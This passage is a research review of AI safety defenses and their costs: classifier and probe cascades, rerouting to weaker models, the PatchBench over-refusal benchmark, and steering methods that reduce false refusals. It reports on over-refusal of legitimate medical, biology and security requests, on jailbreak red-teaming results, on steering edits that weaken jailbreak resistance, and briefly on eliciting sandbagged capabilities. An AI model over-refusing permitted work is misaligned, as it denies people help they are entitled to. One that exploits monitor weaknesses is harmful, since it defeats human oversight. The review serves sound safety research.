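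Their prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. However, it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product. A revised version cut jailbreak success from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

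The 0.38-point figure applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so broader coverage can evidently lead to many more refusals.

False alarms were also more common in conversations and questions about chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. That increase was about nine times the increase for general traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that part of the problem was small models' limited ability to interpret the science.

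Constitutional Classifiers++ adds a probe, largely to save computation. The system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the hidden states of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout every exchange.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a specially trained version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the answer together.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and refuses if the total is too high.

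For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, so the classifier outweighs the probe's alarm. Combining the two also improves detection. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without changing what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of the exchanges sent to the second check would have continued. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

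Paid testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The paper compares this system with three earlier designs.

| System | Computation added, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
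|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. Refusals improved less than the usual description suggests. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that drop is measured from the 0.38 points reported in 2025. The older design, rebuilt for comparison with the newer ones, had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the one with the probe.

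The security ranking is also uncertain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for the two-classifier cascade in the third row, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no evidence of better protection. It is reasonable to conclude that adding the probe made the system use far less compute without a detectable loss of security.

When all detectors were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe alone protected nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Detectors with equal false-alarm rates on general conversation can therefore have different rates on specialists' requests.

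Rerouting added 4 points to false refusals on WildChat for Llama 3, and a matched probe with the same task caused the same rise. Anthropic's 0.05% can't be compared directly with these results because its system looks only for help with a few kinds of weapons, while Zou and colleagues tried to block harmful requests of every kind.

### Long prompts and requests from security workers

Google DeepMind's probes deal with cyberattacks, where harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones. A programmer who asks for a review of vulnerable code may use much the same words as an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports that the work informed probes now running in Google's products.

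They chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of errors instead of fixing one refusal rate. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but choosing them also meant accepting more interruptions for security workers than for everyone else.

The researchers also tested prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. At that length, smoothing scores by averaging over the whole prompt hides a short harmful request, while taking the highest single score gives a harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. The probe they selected for further tests scores every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as informative, and keeps the highest result. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash,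 which they instructed to classify the prompts as a separate check.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over prompt | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
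| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The simple average missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, so good results on short prompts can be almost useless for predicting results on long ones. The selected probe did about as well overall as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and flagged fewer than half as many harmless security prompts. But it missed 26% of conversations that gradually turned malicious, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

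These rates would still be too high for a probe that stopped answers by itself. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a 0.7% false-alarm rate would stop nearly 80 harmless requests for each attack. Kramár and colleagues also found that the weighted error was lower than for either detector alone when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairing the two could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. These error estimates have wide uncertainty, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

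### What a blocked user gets

The obvious objection to a hard stop is that it withholds the whole answer, whereas an edit whose strength varies with the prompt can be slightly wrong and do only slight damage. A probe that checks the answer as it appears may also cut it off after the user has read half of it.

Anthropic addresses mistaken refusals with a second check. When the first check flags a request, the system "escalates it to a manager", in Anthropic's words, instead of refusing immediately. This greatly reduces the number of harmless requests refused, but people whose requests both checks misjudge still get no answer.

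Another option is to hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a safety classifier flagged a request about certain topics, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system told the user. Developers could also choose a plain refusal, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At launch, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. One session may contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier trial's 0.05% of requests, but it suggests that interruptions were far more common.

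Much of the increase was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, and says the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

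A developer can move this boundary a long way, as Anthropic did for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports that its safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

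Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers only as smaller AI systems, so these results are evidence about stopping defenses in general, not probes specifically. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 does use a probe on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model.

Handing requests to a weaker model makes a false alarm much less harmful for someone asking about a blood test, because the weaker model can probably answer well enough. This helps professional biologists less. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

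## Whether standard tests reveal the harm to ordinary users

A large drop in a model's score on an exam like MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, is good evidence that a defense has done damage, but a stable score is harder to interpret because the defense may not have acted on the exam questions. A biologist whose questions keep going to a weaker model knows that the safeguard has made the system less useful, even though the MMLU score may not change. Papers on rerouting and on selective edits cite stable scores on such exams as evidence that their methods do little harm.

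*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a gated defense for Falcon-Mamba, a language model that works without attention. The gate's detector fired on 0.0% of MMLU questions, so the model scored 47.8% with or without the defense. That result does not show whether the detector would fire when a nurse asks how much of a drug is fatal.

### How PatchBench works

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench, released in October 2026, to look for damage to a model's replies to requests similar to those a defense has to block. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of harmful requests and removed duplicates, malformed prompts and prompts with little harmful intent. They gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, flagged 6,380 replies as unsafe and doing what the user had asked. A language model then compared these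 failures in pairs to rank them by harmfulness, and the researchers read the 200 ranked most harmful for each model and kept 50. That left 400 verified failures, each a harmful request that a particular model had answered in usable detail.

For each failure, another language model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 similar prompts. The examples below are invented.

| Prompts | Number | Example | Right response |
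|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 1 | How can I break into a house without setting off the alarm? | Refuse |
| Harmful variants | 19 | How could someone enter a house without triggering its alarm? | Refuse |
| Harmless, same structure | 5 | How can I fry a steak without setting off the alarm? | Answer |
| Harmless, same words | 5 | Which house alarms best deter people from breaking in? | Answer |

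The harmful variants are ten paraphrases, two translations, three prompts with changed punctuation, one with upper and lower case swapped, and three with misspellings or bad grammar.

PatchBench has two scores. The harmful-neighbour correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original request and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. The benign-neighbour preservation score is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. A defended model that refuses 17 of the 20 harmful prompts and 3 of the 10 harmless ones scores 85% for correction and 70% for preservation.

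WildGuard also labels which replies are refusals. It agreed with human judges on 92.6% of replies, missing 11 of the 78 that people called refusals and wrongly labelling 4 of the other 124 as refusals. Errors like these make differences in refusal rates look smaller. If the same error rates applied to the harmless neighbours, a true rise of 32 points in refusals would appear as a rise of about 26.

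More seriously, the preservation score counts any reply that isn't a refusal as preserved, even if the reply is wrong or incoherent.

### Results by method and model

Canesse and colleagues tested a fixed edit and three selective methods (CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer) on one model from each of four developers. Each cell in the table shows the correction score followed by the preservation score, both in percent.

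| | Undefended | Fixed edit | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

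They also measured how far each defense changed the MMLU score, in percentage points.

| | Fixed edit | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −20.81 | −3.44 | −2.50 | −4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | −21.62 | −1.16 | −11.85 | −10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.20 | −0.07 | −5.81 | −2.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −17.20 | −0.52 | −4.00 | −10.20 |

The fixed edit's harm shows up on MMLU. On Gemma, the edit cut preservation from 98.8% to 28.4% and lowered the MMLU score by 17 points. Part of this damage comes from the edit's strength, which the researchers chose mainly to produce refusals without ruining the replies.

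MMLU misses the harm that CAST does to ordinary users. On Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points, or about ten questions on the full test of 14,042, while preservation fell by 26.3 points. On Gemma, MMLU fell by 0.52 points and preservation by 22.0. CAST uses the same vector and strength as the fixed edit, so it changes the model's activations just as heavily when its gate wrongly flags a harmless prompt.

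AlphaSteer preserved about 95% of harmless neighbours on Mistral and Gemma, but each model lost about 10 points on MMLU. The method is designed to keep its change to the activations near zero on harmless prompts, but this constraint probably protects only activations similar to those in its harmless sample. Canesse and colleagues took that sample from everyday instructions and from CoCoNot, a collection about when models should decline, whereas an MMLU prompt contains five solved exam questions followed by a sixth to answer. They also tuned the defenses on refusals and acceptances, so they could have selected a setting that lowered exam accuracy. Sheng and colleagues had reported almost no loss of ability with AlphaSteer, but they didn't use MMLU or test either of these models.

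Across the twelve combinations of a selective method and a model, those that lost most on MMLU tended to lose least on harmless neighbours (rank correlation about −0.6). Twelve related results are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a developer can't use either test in place of the other.

The methods also differed in what triggered their false refusals. On Llama, AlphaSteer refused few harmless prompts that shared words with a harmful request, but many that shared its structure. CAST was also affected more by shared structure on Llama, but more by shared words on Gemma. Testing only prompts with sensitive words would have missed many of the false refusals on Llama.

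### The conflict with published false-refusal scores

In the comparison by Dang and colleagues, AdaSteer reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 7.2% to 1.6%, or from 18 prompts to 4. But in PatchBench, it lowered the same model's preservation score from 97.1% to 65.3%. Similarly, AlphaSteer lowered Llama's XSTest score by 1.2 points in the AlphaSteer paper, but lowered its preservation score by 23.3 points in PatchBench.

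The favorable AdaSteer result has less independent support than it seems to. Dang and colleagues' figures match those Zhao and colleagues published when they introduced the method, except that the XSTest and OKTest labels are swapped, so the two papers probably report the same measurement. Dang and colleagues' labels look correct for Llama, since 1.6% of XSTest's 250 prompts is exactly four.

PatchBench's harmless neighbours seem to have been easier for Llama than XSTest until the defense was switched on. Without the defense, Llama refused 2.9% of the neighbours and 7.2% of XSTest prompts.

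The difference probably comes partly from the attacks. Zhao and colleagues tuned and tested AdaSteer against jailbreaks that use role-play, ciphers or computed strings of characters. These don't look like XSTest questions, so a defense can tell them apart partly by form. PatchBench's published examples are plainly worded requests, such as one for ways to silence a pistol with household materials. To block that request and still answer a harmless question about silencers, a defense has to distinguish them by what the user wants.

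The fitting data also differed. Zhao and colleagues fitted and adjusted AdaSteer with OR-Bench prompts, so it had already been tuned on the kind of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that XSTest contains. Canesse and colleagues fitted it with the same everyday instructions and CoCoNot prompts that they used for AlphaSteer.

The strength and placement of the edit may also matter. Zhao and colleagues steered at every layer. Canesse and colleagues pushed towards refusal from the middle layers onwards, but applied the correction that restores answers only in the last quarter of the model, which may be too late to undo a refusal. Canesse and colleagues chose their settings by averaging success on four groups of prompts: the original requests, the harmful variants and the two kinds of harmless neighbour. Harmless neighbours therefore made up half the average, so the losses did not arise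 because tuning ignored them.

The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues counted only full answers as successes, so partial refusals lowered AdaSteer's score. WildGuard tends to miss refusals. Both choices should have made AdaSteer look worse on XSTest than in PatchBench.

Both results can be correct, because tuning AdaSteer to spare familiar kinds of dangerous-sounding question doesn't guarantee that it will spare questions close to the ones it has to block. PatchBench is the more relevant test for people who ask such questions, although its 31.8-point loss comes from one implementation and a more careful one might do better. Other results, including those of Lu and colleagues for retrained circuit breakers, support the general pattern.

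### How a large loss disappears in an average

Suppose that 0.5% of harmless requests lie close to a harmful topic. That share is an assumption, and the true one will vary from service to service. If a defense refuses 26.3 percentage points more of those requests, as CAST did on Llama, and treats all others as before, the overall refusal rate rises by

0.005 × 26.3 = 0.13 percentage points

The result for other shares is proportional.

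| Share of harmless requests near a harmful topic | Rise in overall refusal rate | Extra refusals per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 263 |
| 0.5% | 0.13 points | 1,315 |
| 2% | 0.53 points | 5,260 |
| 10% | 2.63 points | 26,300 |

A rise of 0.13 points is easy to miss. A sample of 500 ordinary requests, the number Zou and colleagues used, would include two or three near a harmful topic and produce, on average, fewer than one extra refusal.

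People who work near a forbidden subject get most of the extra refusals, as they do most false alarms from probes. A person who sends 20 requests a day, with the typical 0.5% near a harmful topic, would get about ten extra refusals a year. A security analyst whose 20 daily requests are all about attacks and vulnerabilities would get about five a day. Others in a similar position include doctors and nurses who ask about overdoses, lawyers who need to know how a fraud worked, and people trying to find out whether they are victims of a crime. Security workers are the best represented in these results, since 58% of Llama's failures in PatchBench are cyber requests. Medicine isn't one of the benchmark's three broad categories (weapons; cyber; and crimes, fraud and abuse), so the benchmark's figures are only indirect evidence about medical questions.

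The calculation could overstate or understate the loss. Mistral Large wrote the harmless neighbours to resemble particular harmful requests, and most real questions about security or medicine are probably less similar to an attack. That would make the true loss smaller than 26.3 points. But many of CAST's false refusals on Llama came from structure shared with harmful requests. Even a question about cooking could be refused for that reason, so the share of requests at risk may be larger than the share on dangerous topics.

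Even an average false-refusal rate over harmless prompts that look dangerous can hide new refusals. Dang and colleagues compared replies with and without TERM to the same 550 harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest. On Qwen3-14B, about 9 prompts went from refused to answered and 33 from answered to refused. With TERM, each of the five Qwen3 models they examined this way refused some harmless prompts it had previously answered, including Qwen3-8B, whose average false-refusal rate fell from 4.74% to 3.97%.

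### What a one-letter answer leaves out

An MMLU answer is usually a single letter, so small errors have little chance to build up. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance, at each token, of a mistake that ruins the answer. A one-token answer would fail 0.1% of the time, while a 500-token answer would fail 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

Guessing further reduces the measured harm. If a defense completely ruined the reasoning of a model that normally scores 68% on a tenth of the questions, the model would still get about a quarter of those right by chance, and its score would fall by only about four points. A probe that reads the answer as the model generates it has almost nothing to read when the answer is one letter, so MMLU can't show how often the probe would interrupt a long answer.

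Tests that require the model to write more sometimes reveal larger losses. Dang and colleagues ran TERM on the full MMLU and GSM8K test sets and had the models generate their answers on both.

| | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TERM | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.82% | 70.09% | 86.88% | 84.15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.84% | 73.70% | 91.13% | 87.34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.76% | 73.80% | 88.25% | 88.17% |

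TERM lowered Qwen's arithmetic score by 3.79 points but its MMLU score by only 0.14. Gemma lost almost nothing on either test. These losses are modest, but reporting only MMLU would have made them look close to zero.

Refusal counts can be just as poor a measure of writing quality. In the same comparison, Llama with CAST refused 6.0% of XSTest prompts, slightly fewer than the undefended model's 7.2%. But it scored 37.76% on AlpacaEval, well below the 50% that indicates parity.

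Sheng and colleagues found much larger losses with circuit breakers. On Llama 3.1, the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 84.8%. The GSM8K score fell from 81% to 48%, the score on a harder mathematics test fell from 45% to 18%, and the AlpacaEval score was 23.7%. On Qwen2.5, the GSM8K score fell from 96% to 17%. These results are hard to reconcile with the original release, in which Llama 3 lost 0.1 points on GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method on different models, so the losses may have come from the training rather than the method itself. A developer who trains circuit breakers for a new model would still be unwise to assume that the original scores will carry over.

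Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) also show directly that scoring a single token can mislead. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, they edited the hidden states of a rerouted model to restore an ability that its training had locked behind a password. Judged by the answer letter alone, the edit recovered 89% of the lost performance. When the model wrote freely, its text scored 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 when it had the password, and only 35% of the performance came back in coherent form. The experiment removed a restriction rather than adding a defense, but the measurement problem is the same.

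### Llama-4-Scout and the limits of the benchmark

Most of the PatchBench results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Canesse and colleagues repeated the refusal test on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total and uses only some of them for each token.

| Llama-4-Scout | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.0% | 98.6% |
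| Fixed edit | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AdaSteer | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7% | 74.8% |

More protection again came with more false refusals, but the ranking of the methods changed. AlphaSteer had the best average preservation on the smaller models but the worst here. The fixed edit lost only 4.1 points, probably because its push was weaker relative to the model's own states, and it stopped fewer attacks than on any of the smaller models. CAST's gate seems not to have helped, since CAST preserved as many harmless neighbours as the fixed edit but its rate of stopping harmful prompts was 18 points lower. A method's ranking on small models may therefore not hold on large ones.

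The results also depend on which model writes the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, and Canesse and colleagues describe the differences as marginal. But CAST's preservation score fell by about 10 points, from 70.8% to 60.6% on Llama and from 76.8% to 66.4% on Gemma. The finding that CAST does hidden damage still holds, but the figure of 26.3 points is approximate.

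Canesse and colleagues checked roughly 50 of the generated neighbourhoods by hand before finalizing the instructions for writing them, so some prompts labelled harmless may deserve a refusal. The source prompts are all in English. Each model's 500 or so harmless neighbours come in groups of ten around the same 50 requests, which makes differences of a few points between methods unreliable. The researchers say that PatchBench doesn't cover every kind of jailbreak or harm, and that the methods are sensitive to their settings. They leave open how to measure the accumulated side effects when a developer repairs many failures at once.

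### Uses with little evidence

PatchBench, XSTest and MMLU send one prompt at a time, so they miss errors that depend on earlier turns. In a long conversation, a gate may react to an earlier mention of a dangerous subject even when the latest message is harmless. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work, and the effect on harmless long conversations has been studied even less.

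Software agents could be more exposed to false refusals than chat users because they carry out tasks in many steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a false refusal, an agent would encounter at least one in about 22% of 50-step tasks. Some agents could recover by trying another approach, while others would abandon the task. Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on ordinary tool use and found no loss, but that test is a narrow basis for judging long tasks.

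Errors may also accumulate in models that reason at length before answering, since an edit may act on thousands of tokens that the user never reads. Sheng and colleagues say that AlphaSteer's effectiveness on large reasoning models is unknown. Zhao and colleagues haven't verified AdaSteer on models with more than 30 billion parameters, and the largest model used to test TERM had 32 billion.

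## Whether false refusals can be steered away without weakening safety

If a defense makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, a developer can try a second edit that pushes hidden states away from refusal. This edit needs no retraining, but it may also affect how the model handles harmful requests and undo some of the protection.

### Choosing a direction for every prompt

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) uses one refusal vector to push prompts that seem harmful towards refusal and all other prompts away from it. The method computes this vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions and applies it only in the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, vectors from the middle layers made words such as "cannot" and "rejected" more likely, while those from early and late layers did not.

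To choose the direction of the push, the system adds an agreeable opening such as "Sure" after the prompt and measures how the hidden state changes. It then compares that change with the average change for known harmful prompts. The score s is their cosine similarity, averaged over several layers:

h′ = h + αv if s ≥ T, and h′ = h − αv if s < T

With a threshold T of 0.75, a prompt with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 at two layers has a score of 0.70, so the system steers the model towards answering. The method steers on every prompt, whereas conditional activation steering leaves some prompts alone. If the method misclassifies a harmful prompt as harmless, the model is therefore less protected against that prompt than it would be with no defense.

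Each cell below shows the result without SCANS, then with it, in percent.

| | Safe XSTest prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0 / 9.2 | 53.7 / 0.3 | 100 / 93.5 | 47.2 / 40.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4 / 7.2 | 20.3 / 0.3 | 99.5 / 97.5 | 53.6 / 53.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8 / 5.6 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 88.0 / 87.0 | 49.9 / 46.8 |
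| Vicuna 13B | 16.8 / 9.2 | 19.3 / 3.3 | 98.0 / 93.5 | 55.8 / 55.0 |

False refusals fell by an average of 24.7 points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. The models still refused at least 98.9% of AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. The method did less well on XSTest's unsafe questions, where Llama 2 7B went from answering none of the 200 to answering 13.

Cao and colleagues describe the models' ability as "almost unchanged". That is fair for the two larger models but not for Llama 2 7B, which lost 6.7 points on MMLU.

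The results also depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.70, Llama 2 7B refused 33.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, and at 0.80 it refused only 71% of the unsafe ones. Cao and colleagues say they chose 0.75 because of these results, so they tuned the method on a benchmark they also used to test it. Their main experiments include no jailbreaks, and SCANS did little against them in Luo and colleagues' tests.

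### Jailbreaks after the repair

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether edits meant to reduce false refusals change anything else about the model. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. An edit has general specificity if the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, and control specificity if the model still refuses plain harmful requests. It has robust specificity if the model also refuses harmful requests that include a jailbreak.

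Goyal and Daumé compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One, partial orthogonalization, comes from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), which found that removing an unmodified false-refusal vector also made a model more likely to answer harmful requests, because the vectors for false and proper refusals overlap. Partial orthogonalization therefore subtracts the overlap from the false-refusal vector before using it. For the other four methods, Goyal and Daumé added examples of proper refusals to the training data, so that every method included something to help preserve safety.

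The table gives the results for partial orthogonalization, before and after the edit. A classifier judged whether replies to harmful requests were safe.

| | Harmless PHTest prompts answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% / 93% | 97% / 94% | 55% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% / 91% | 88% / 93% | 60% / 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% / 96% | 95% / 96% | 92% / 83% |
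| Gemma 2 2B | 63% / 72% | 92% / 96% | 60% / 50% |

The jailbreak test, with 2,500 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful request, shows a loss of safety on every model that isn't apparent from the first two columns. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five methods lowered the share of safe replies to jailbreaks by 19 to 30 percentage points. The largest drop was from 55% to 25%, which the paper's text reports as a "55%" drop because it gives losses relative to the starting rate. Leaving the proper refusals out of the training data made little difference.

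Ability scores mostly changed little, although one method lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. The GSM8K results are weak evidence because the starting scores were so low that a loss could easily go undetected. Qwen scored only 19% without a defense, while other studies report 86% or more for the same model. Gemma scored zero with or without steering, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format.

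Goyal and Daumé offer a plausible explanation for the jailbreak results. When they plotted Qwen's hidden states, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay much closer to ordinary harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. An edit that makes the model more likely to answer prompts in that region will also make jailbreaks more likely to succeed.

They tested edits that act on every prompt, not selective ones. AdaSteer, which Zhao and colleagues tuned partly on jailbreaks, improved both measures on Llama 3.1 in its own paper, so reducing false refusals doesn't always weaken safety. Goyal and Daumé accept that such tuning could help but doubt that the benefit would carry over to new attacks.

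*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides some support for selective repairs. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a dangerous-sounding sentence. The average false-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the proper-refusal direction, and false-refusal directions varied by task. Removing the single proper-refusal direction reduced proper refusals more than false ones. An edit fitted to each task eliminated the false refusals with less damage to the proper ones. But this approach requires the system to identify the task correctly, and attackers can disguise harmful requests as ordinary tasks.

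### Side effects of steering for other purposes

Steering can weaken safety even when the developer isn't trying to change refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models for two ordinary purposes, to make them more willing to help with harmless instructions and to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. Both edits worked, with Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless instructions falling from 18% to 1% and its share of valid JSON output rising from 69% to 81%.

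Both edits also made the models less safe. With the helpfulness edit, Llama 3 8B answered 38.5% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, up from 2%. The JSON edit raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, although formatting has nothing to do with safety. An automated attack that required no access to the steering succeeded against Llama 2 77% of the time without either edit, 95% with the helpfulness edit and 88.75% with the JSON edit.

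Xiong and colleagues found that both edits changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of the reply, where a model usually commits to refusing or answering. As a partial remedy, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to compute the helpfulness vector. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 36% to 5%, close to the undefended model's 4% in that comparison. The automated attack's success rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% for the undefended model.

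In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of behaviours on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised attack success by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. A vector for self-awareness made attacks easier and reduced false refusals of harmless prompts, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made attacks harder and sharply increased false refusals.

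### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the model refuses when the second exceeds 3, so the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). A developer wants replies in a fixed format, which depends on the first number, and computes the steering vector v = (3, −1). Its cosine similarity with r is −1/√10, or about −0.32. Removing the overlap, as in the last column of the table, leaves (3, 0).

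| Prompt | Unsteered | Add (3, −1) | Add (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (1, 6): refused | (4, 5): refused | (4, 6): refused |
| Jailbreak | (1, 3.5): refused | (4, 2.5): answered | (4, 3.5): refused |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding | (1, 3.2): refused by mistake | (4, 2.2): answered | (4, 3.2): refused by mistake |

A vector of (3, 1) would instead make refusals of every kind more likely. Plain harmful requests can be a poor test because they start so far above the threshold that a small push doesn't bring them below it. Removing the overlap restores protection against the jailbreak but also brings back the false refusal, because the same −1 had removed both.

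In five of the six models, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much each vector changed the success of one simple attack, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. When Li and colleagues removed the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap is evidently a good predictor of a vector's effect but only part of the cause. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may recreate the removed overlap.

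### Learning what to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, replied that a developer can remove most of the safety cost by learning which direction to take out. (They call their method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering.) If u is the learned direction, with length one, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (v·u)u, rescaled to the original length of v

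Training looks for the u that makes a safety loss as small as possible within two limits. The safety loss compares the probabilities of refusal words, such as "cannot", at the start of replies to harmful prompts:

safety loss = average of the sum of p log(p/q) over refusal words

Here p is a word's probability in the unsteered model and q its probability in the steered one. If p is 0.8 and steering lowers q to 0.4, that word contributes 0.55. If steering raises q to 0.9, it contributes −0.09, so training can reward a vector that makes the model safer than it was before steering.

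An effect loss measures how far replies drift from those that the original vector produced, and it must stay below a small tolerance, ε. A false-refusal loss measures any rise in refusal words on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, and its limit is zero. Training combines the three:

total loss = safety loss + λ₁(effect loss − ε) + λ₂(false-refusal loss)

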